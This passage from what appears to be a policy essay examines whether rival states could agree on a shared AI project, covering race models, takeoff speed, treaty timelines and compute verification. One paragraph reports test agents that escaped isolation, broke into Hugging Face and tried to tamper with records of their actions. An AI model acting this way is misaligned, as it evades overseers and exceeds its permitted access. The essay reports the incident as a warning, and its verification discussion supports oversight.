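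The first reason could explain why both states are optimistic. Each could try to correct the other's estimate by showing what its AI can do, but the other has reason to doubt what it is shown, because a state also gets a larger share by claiming to be ahead. Convincing proof might require a state to reveal the methods that put it ahead.

The second reason is more serious for an AI authority. If power is about to shift, the rising state cannot credibly promise that it won't use its future strength to demand more, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. The problem is worst when the states are dividing a source of power. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 for a few small Finnish islands. Finland may have refused, and then fought a war, because giving up the islands would have made the next demand harder to resist.

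Handing over researchers, chips and model weights could weaken a country in the same way. Suppose the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will seize everything once superintelligence exists. The follower must then be promised 47 per cent of the prize to expect the 23 per cent it needs. A leader that intends to keep its word still needs 54 per cent. Together they need 101 per cent, so no split can satisfy both. If the follower puts the chance of a seizure above 77 per cent, even a promise of the entire prize is too little.

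Goodwill at the signing can't fix this, because the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. The United States cut off atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, even though the two had been wartime allies and had signed an agreement. If Fearon is right about deterrence, nuclear weapons might give China some protection against the worst kind of seizure, but it could still lose access to the project's AI. The Netherlands or South Korea would have to rely on another country's nuclear weapons.

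The parties can reduce the problem by limiting what any one of them could seize. MacAskill's plan includes off switches and divided model weights in case the United States, which would host half the data centres, tries to take control after AGI exists. If the technology allowed, decrypting the weights would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would be most useful before the first decryption. The project has to run its model to benefit from it, so the founders would also need to protect the machines running it.

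A race also has a commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country expecting its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to start a preventive war, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate it. The risk of such a war raises *r*, which makes an agreement more valuable, but the same distrust makes the agreement harder to reach.

### How rivals behave during a race

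So far *r* has been a fixed number, but the danger of a race depends on how the competitors run it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model of this that much later work builds on. Each of *n* teams has some ability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. (This *s* is unrelated to the share in the joining condition.) The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so a weak team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to its *s*.

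Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less caution. If every team knows every team's ability, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to undercut it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues'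 formulas, with µ set at 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, mergers usually make a race safer even if more than one team remains. When everyone's ability is known, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent, and halving enmity as well cuts it to 23 per cent. But if teams know only their own ability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, a race can also be safer if teams know everyone's ability than if they know only their own.

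Negotiating a joint project could make a later race more dangerous, given the finding that knowledge of a rival's capabilities increases danger. To agree on shares, states have to learn how strong the other side is. If the talks then fail, they may go back to racing, knowing more about how close their rival is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety research. They race when the risk is low, but only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

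Suppose the risk of disaster is constant once AI has overtaken safety research, and profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 4 per cent if both pace. Pacing is then better for both if racing brings more than a 6 per cent chance of disaster a year. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the damage to everyone else. Faster safety research also helps, though it cannot by itself rule out a race.

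Restraint becomes harder if the firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues probably reach a different conclusion about openness because the teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so openness helps discourage cheating. An agreement between states would last for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide, although they say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

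### Does a worse disaster make agreement easier?

In the joining condition, a greater danger from racing always lowers both sides' demands. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, the size of the disaster makes no difference. The first state to deploy AGI receives (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other receives *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. Here *V* is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, *D* is the cost of a disaster to each state, *I* is the leader's investment, and *S* is the follower's share of the prize. The cost of disaster is the same on both sides. It cancels when Tan looks for the point at which going first becomes better than going second:

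*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]

For example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of safety, a disaster would cost each state twenty times the investment, and the winner takes everything. A state will deploy once AGI is worth 1.1 times the investment, but after counting the risk, the leader breaks even only at 3.3 times. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

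A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry, because it believes it is protecting the world by going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it could lead the most worried government to race hardest.

The cancellation assumes that a state that waits will still face the same risk from its rival. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it applies much less to an agreement under which both stop, because the chance of disaster then falls. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work, because it leaves the winner's prize intact, but his model supports sharing that prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent would delay deployment until AGI was worth 5.6 times the investment, which is when the two states together would want to deploy. A joint project is one way to guarantee such a share, provided the leader can't later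 take it back.

In other models, a large enough danger can lead rivals to cooperate. According to Tan's summary, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could make cooperation possible.

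Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, give formulas for how large the danger must be. Each state chooses to race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or to pause and put safety first. They measure the cost of disaster against the value of a safe victory. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, the formulas give three results:

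- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above about 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In an unequal contest, a leader that fears disaster may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

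In the middle range, states need assurance more than new incentives. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race to superintelligence is already a "trust dilemma" of this kind, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be, and American and Chinese leaders may not agree about that.

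### Should the leader race on?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing, say it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or probably will. Supporters also argue that delay postpones the benefits and that safety researchers need advanced models to work with. Both of these arguments also favour an authority that builds AI. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI. A faster and more open race might shorten that period.

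The leader's best argument for refusing, though, is probably that it can't trust a joint project. In the first illustration, the follower needs 23 per cent, which leaves the leader at most 77, and the leader needs 54 to match its prospects in the race. It should refuse if it thinks there is more than about a 29 per cent chance that the follower will secretly break the agreement and take everything. A comfortable lead strengthens this argument, because the leader could use some of it to improve safety, as the leading team does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It might then face less danger racing alone than in a slow joint project where spies could steal its models.

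Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice with a series of simple payoffs. In the argument for racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

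That is true only in the strict sense. With those payoffs, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. The argument works only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival at least 50 per cent likely to hold back too.

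They also argue that a state's own choice affects those odds. Starting a race may convince a rival that it has to race too, whereas deterrence or an enforceable agreement may persuade it not to. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They thought this was unrealistic in 2025, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. That argument would be weaker if governments began to invest heavily.

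Their arguments about the dangers are stronger. Solving alignment would not by itself prevent misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns or a gradual transfer of power to AI. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if its developer would lose too much by stopping. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. This partly answers the claim that safety research needs frontier models, since researchers also need time with them.

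The reward for winning is also uncertain. A model slightly better than a rival's may not let its owner dominate anyone, and rivals can steal weights or sabotage data centres to keep the gap small. Barnett and Scher list seven things an American national project would have to do to succeed: keep its lead, build advanced AI despite any technical limits, keep it from terrorists, avoid war, avoid losing control, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be less than half. The seven are surely not independent, but a state that considers only its chance of finishing first ignores most of them.

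A state that fears a hostile rival may still have reason to negotiate. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a supporter of racing who says that the winner takes all and that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. If the first claim is true, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, and it should give up a good deal to avoid that. Racing is the safer choice only if the second claim is also true. A leader that could reliably detect a secret programme, and was far enough ahead to respond before it succeeded, would have little to lose by pausing to negotiate.

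## Does agreement depend mainly on takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed partly determines how much time governments have to negotiate. It also affects how many of them have to agree and how strongly they want to.

### Slow and fast takeoffs

In a slow takeoff, many years could pass between the first AI that matches human researchers and the first that far surpasses them. Governments could watch AI take over jobs, break into networks and ignore instructions, so they would not have to rely on theories about the danger. But methods would also spread, new countries would learn to make advanced chips, and more developers would reach the frontier. A deal that needed two governments at the start might need ten by the end, with 45 bilateral relationships to manage instead of one. Each government would also have companies, workers and ministries that depended on its AI industry.

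A fast takeoff means fewer parties need to agree, because countries that are behind have no time to catch up. It also makes losing the race much worse, which gives the parties more reason to agree. But governments may not have time to sign an agreement.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest how fast a takeoff could be. Once AI does all the work of AI research, Bostrom's feedback loop speeds progress up, while new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between these two effects. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on past progress in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about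 a year and a half. They stress that there might well be other bottlenecks, such as training runs that last three months or more, or a shortage of compute for experiments.

This is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, since his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days. Diplomats would have some months to respond, though the pace of change would increase each month.

Agreement is easiest if governments expect a fast takeoff several years before it happens. MacAskill argues that American leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would be more willing to pay for a joint project. But once the explosion had started, they would have little time to set one up.

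Even then, expecting a fast takeoff could make things worse by tempting rivals to strike first, a danger Chan and colleagues also raise. A government that expects a fast takeoff but doesn't fear losing control of AI has a good reason to race.

The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. The post is about safety, but its argument partly applies to diplomacy. Governments have little reason to act during ten quiet years, but three years of visible acceleration might give them one. However, Bostrom's reason for starting early still applies, since states will probably know more about who is winning once takeoff is under way.

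### How long treaties take

Major arms-control treaties have usually taken much longer than three years. The last column of this table shows when an agreement that governments began in December 2026 would take effect if it took as long as each treaty did.

| Agreement | Starting point | In force | Time taken | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International working group, March 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years | January 2044 |
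| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | May 2038 |
| The same treaty | First American draft, August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months | July 2031 |
| Intelsat interim agreement | Kennedy's offer, July 1961 | August 1964 | 3 years 1 month | January 2030 |
| US–Soviet interim agreement on missiles (SALT I) | Formal talks, November 1969 | October 1972 | 2 years 11 months | November 2029 |
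| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months | June 2027 |

Most current forecasts for AI are shorter. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that, according to tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

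The most important recent evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

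The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also responded to METR's findings and now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes its forecasters' estimates of a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did from its first American draft would come at least three years too late.

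The rate of progress matters even if nobody can say when research will be automated. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives an older estimate that this length doubles every seven months, and an estimate of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. If negotiators started when models could do one-hour tasks and finished four years and seven months later, models would by then be doing tasks of nearly six working weeks at the older rate. At the newer rate, the tasks would take a person more than 25 years, but that is too far beyond the data to mean much. Even at the older rate, the negotiators would have written their first draft for much weaker systems than those that existed when they finished.

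There are good reasons to doubt the earliest dates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that the length of real research tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Forecasts also keep changing. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made only a small change in August 2026, but by November one of its forecasters had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Because the forecasts are this unstable, they can't show that there is no time for a treaty.

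Negotiators spent most of the time before these treaties disagreeing, so the treaty dates are also less discouraging than they look. American and Soviet negotiators spent much of 1965 to 1967 arguing over whether West Germany could share control of NATO's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not accept mandatory short-notice inspections for chemical weapons until 1987, and 65 countries then had to ratify the finished convention before it could take effect. By contrast, American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963, and it was in force by October. They had been discussing a test ban for years, but finished quickly once they left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to inspect.

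Governments can also pause first and write the treaty later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. The AI Futures Project recommends a similar order for AI, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The speed of AI progress can affect whether governments reach an agreement, but an agreement can also change that speed.

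### How concentrated is the chip supply?

A monopoly created by agreement needs the consent of every state that could build frontier AI independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. It also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

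The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that states can restrict a technology that is already widespread. Chemical plants operate all over the world, and the convention's inspectors visit them in dozens of countries. But the convention took 17 years. It also let countries keep their chemical industries while giving up the weapons, whereas an AI authority would ask them to give up the most valuable part of their AI industries.

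However, the concentrated control over chips that would let a few governments enforce an agreement could also persuade one of them that it doesn't need partners. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead.

Takeoff speed also affects which countries are important to an agreement. An intelligence explosion driven by better software would run largely on existing chips, so the countries that already had them would remain the important ones. In a slow takeoff, China would have time to build more of its own chip supply chain, and other countries might do the same.

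### How large is the lead?

A state that is far ahead will demand more from an agreement than one in a close race, as the United States did in 1946. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on limiting missiles in 1969, they had roughly the same number of long-range missiles on land, and they reached an interim agreement in under three years. Two cases can't prove the point, and by 1969 the governments had also had 23 years to get used to the danger.

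A fast takeoff makes a given lead more valuable. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, a six-month lead could equal up to five years of progress at today's pace. A government with a slight lead might therefore refuse to negotiate, while its rival became desperate for talks.

An agreement may be easier to reach if neither side knows who will win, since each can then see it as insurance. Overconfidence on both sides doesn't help, as the joining condition showed. Outsiders also find it hard to learn who is ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Governments would face the same difficulty in negotiations, because the best proof of a lead may also help the other side close it.

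### Do both sides fear the race?

Much of what rivals gain from an agreement comes from avoiding the extra danger of a race, so both have to believe in that danger. If only one side fears a disaster, the other can wait for the first to slow down.

In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. But American and Soviet leaders had understood for decades that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, and had still built tens of thousands of warheads. Fear of the race makes agreement possible, but the parties still have to work out what each will give up.

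Even the fear of AI is not yet shared. The Indian Express reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, several rival companies supported him but President Trump did not. Better measurements of AI progress might persuade more people. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. But a government could also treat such evidence as a reason to race harder.

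### Would an accident bring governments together?

A visible accident can change minds faster than a forecast can. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Convention on Early Notification was in force six months later. The convention obliges countries to report accidents whose radiation might cross their borders, but it does not limit anyone's reactors.

An earlier nuclear accident took much longer to have an effect. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over islanders and a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the next month. The Partial Test Ban came nine years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened American and Soviet leaders much more than the accident had.

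A serious AI incident has already happened, and no government responded by giving up frontier development. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

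Another shock came that December, when advances in cryptography threatened widely used encryption. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies issued a joint statement, and that companies including Amazon, Google and OpenAI joined the government in urging a rapid move to stronger encryption. Rival companies can evidently act together quickly when they face the same threat. But all of them gain from better encryption, and none had to stop training models.

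An accident could push governments away from an agreement. If an AI system disabled a power grid by mistake, generals might conclude that they needed a system with the same capability. A slow takeoff probably gives the world more accidents to learn from while AI is still weak enough to contain. In a fast takeoff, the first accident that frightened everyone might be irreversible.

### Can governments speak for their developers?

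A government can't promise to stop work that it doesn't control or even know about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AI development as mostly private, with very little government oversight. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked the federal rule that required companies to report safety tests on large models. It has also encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

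The law might let the American government take control quickly. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and can direct the distribution of scarce materials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use these powers, without nationalising any company, to buy so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute what the act allows, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

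Government control of AI development would make an agreement easier to carry out, but it might also make governments less willing to agree. A national project would have officials whose careers depended on winning, and its secrecy would alarm rivals. In 1946 the American government had no companies to persuade, but it still did not agree with the Soviet Union on terms for controlling atomic energy.

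An agreement needs the legal power to stop developers and enough information to know whether they have stopped. This is much less than a national project. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their AI research is now automated, because current reporting rules either don't properly cover this or don't specify what to measure.

### What can governments prepare beforehand?

Negotiators finished the Early Notification convention quickly, partly because they could start from guidelines on reporting accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The ozone treaties followed a similar course. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The convention set no limits on chemicals, but it provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which governments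 adopted in 1987 and which took effect in 1989.

MacAskill wants a draft for an AI project for much the same reason. A sudden event might change political opinion, and hurried leaders would probably use whatever plan was available, so a bad draft could do lasting damage. Barnett and Scher want governments to go further and prepare the Off Switch itself, along with emergency plans for AI developers and states. They argue that even people who doubt the case for a Halt should want to be able to order one.

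Some preparations for an agreement take longer than drafting it. Physical inspections could begin at once, but Scher and Thiergart expect most other ways of checking compliance to need years of research. Governments could do that research after agreeing in principle if takeoff were slow, but in a fast takeoff they would have to rely on the methods that already existed.

### When would speed matter most?

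Any agreement between rivals seems to require that both sides believe they have more to lose from racing than from sharing control, and that each government can stop its own developers. An agreed monopoly also requires that the states able to break it be few enough to bargain with or weak enough to restrain. This is true for now because the chip supply is concentrated, but that may not last.

Accidents and a close race make agreement more likely, but governments have reached agreements without either. Preparation is helpful when there is plenty of time and close to necessary when there is not. But a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy achieved little in 1946 because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted different things.

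Agreement would depend mainly on takeoff speed if the United States and China were already willing and able to share control, and if takeoff were too fast even for a temporary pause. A takeoff lasting days would be that fast. In one lasting 18 months, governments that wanted to stop could announce a pause within weeks and negotiate the rest afterwards, but there would be very little time to change the minds of governments that did not want to stop.

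The three years between the American atomic plan and the first Soviet bomb would have been enough time to negotiate an agreement if both governments had wanted one. Slower AI progress would help most if governments used the extra years to learn how dangerous the race was and to gain control over their developers. If they instead spent those years building larger AI industries, a slow takeoff could make agreement less likely.

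## How would members check that nobody is cheating?

Members of an agreed monopoly have two things to check: that nobody carries out a large training run outside the project, and that the project itself does only what they agreed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the work down into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

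- The country has declared all its large clusters of AI chips.
- Those clusters do no large jobs apart from the declared ones.
- Each declared job is what its owner says it is.
- The job complies with the rules.

A cheat has to get only one false claim past the inspectors, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check.

### What the strictest draft would monitor

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires written approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site give approval after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could withdraw the ones whose weights were public.

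These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Other treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set their first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Any such threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve.

To enforce the limits, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits and when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered them. The times to reach the limits assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

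| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need two years to train a banned model, which is too slow to be practical. If the limit were 1,000 chips, an unmonitored cluster could do it in 12 days. A low limit also makes it harder to combine several small clusters for one large run. Scher and colleagues might eventually lower the limit to eight chips, but smaller clusters are harder to find, and a much lower limit would start to affect hobbyists.

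The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but the proposal's timetable puts the smallest ones in the second year. Members would have to tolerate some unregistered clusters for many months, though most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities that governments could register quickly.

### Finding the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Under the draft, monitors would follow each new chip through packaging and sale until somebody installed it in a declared cluster. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used to make most of the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that searching for secret data centres would be less reliable, because several smaller ones can increasingly work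 together as one.

No international system tracks AI chips yet, and a new one would miss the chips already sold. Sales records would help find most of these, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure would be enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips. China is also developing its own supply chain, so the system would need monitors in Chinese factories too.

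Inspecting a declared data centre requires no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and come back to check that nothing has moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the draft, governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

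A register contains only what a government chooses to declare. For suspected secret sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues base this provision, has the better rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

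Members can use satellites to look for data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s or more usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature, and intelligence agencies can probably find most such sites already. Satellite images are less reliable for clusters of about 1,000 chips and little use for smaller ones. Electricity data can also point to a large hidden site, and governments can share it more freely than most intelligence. But an aluminium smelter may use as much power as a data centre, so someone still has to visit the site to confirm what it is. Neither method shows what a data centre is computing.

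### Finding out what the chips did

A registered cluster could be answering customers' questions, which the draft allows, or training a banned model. One way to tell is to have the operator record every job. Inspectors would then add up the recorded chip-hours and check that any unaccounted for were too few to train a banned model.

Members would find the low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP much harder to check than a higher one, though it may be safer in theory. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, or 0.3 per cent of a year, so its records would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of its time. At MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years for a forbidden run, so rough records would be enough.

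Inspectors also need to know whether the records are true. They could rerun a sample of the jobs and compare the results, but the owner would have to hand over code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and admit that building one would be difficult.

Hardware could provide evidence that depends less on the operator's honesty. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that log the chip's activity and allow only approved system software to run. These could give the clearest view, but current versions are probably hackable, and a country may not trust a rival's chip designer. Other devices could monitor existing chips from outside by intercepting the data that passes between them or measuring their power use. Engineers still have to develop these devices and test them against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart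 think one kind of add-on security processor could be ready to install in less than two years. Scher and colleagues expect chips secure enough for remote monitoring to take two to five years.

Checking that nobody is training a new model is easier than checking what people do with existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought monitoring use mattered less because existing models did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. That is harder to believe after METR's October 2026 assessment, which attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Inspectors may now need to check what researchers ask their models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

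### Asking the people involved

Anyone who works on a secret project might reveal it. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. American and Chinese officials would also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If many of them stopped publishing and left their jobs, other governments might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

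Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, and they are the main way to detect banned research that uses few chips. But their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War. Outsiders learned of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. AI could make such disclosures rarer, since a project that automates its research has fewer people who might talk.

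### Checking the project itself

Members would learn little from these methods about the authority's own laboratory, which has declared its chips and has permission to use them. They need to know what the laboratory is training, what its models can do and who is using them.

An international project could adopt the internal checks that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a purely American one. Technical staff would report to the leadership regularly, whenever training compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. A board of technical experts would have to approve important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing model more access to other systems. Auditors would examine how the managers handled risk, and worried employees could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret.

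Urgent warnings would need a faster route. The United States set up a system for critical intelligence in 1959, and within a year cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In an international project, each major member should probably have its own experts on the board and receive warnings directly. Otherwise the host government could learn of a dangerous new ability first and decide what to tell its partners.

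Members would also want to test the models. Scher and Thiergart point out that members must be sure the model they test is the one in use. Secure hardware could help confirm this. But even a test on the right model may miss a dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Members could therefore check that the project had followed its procedures, but not that its models were safe.

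### When inspection reveals too much

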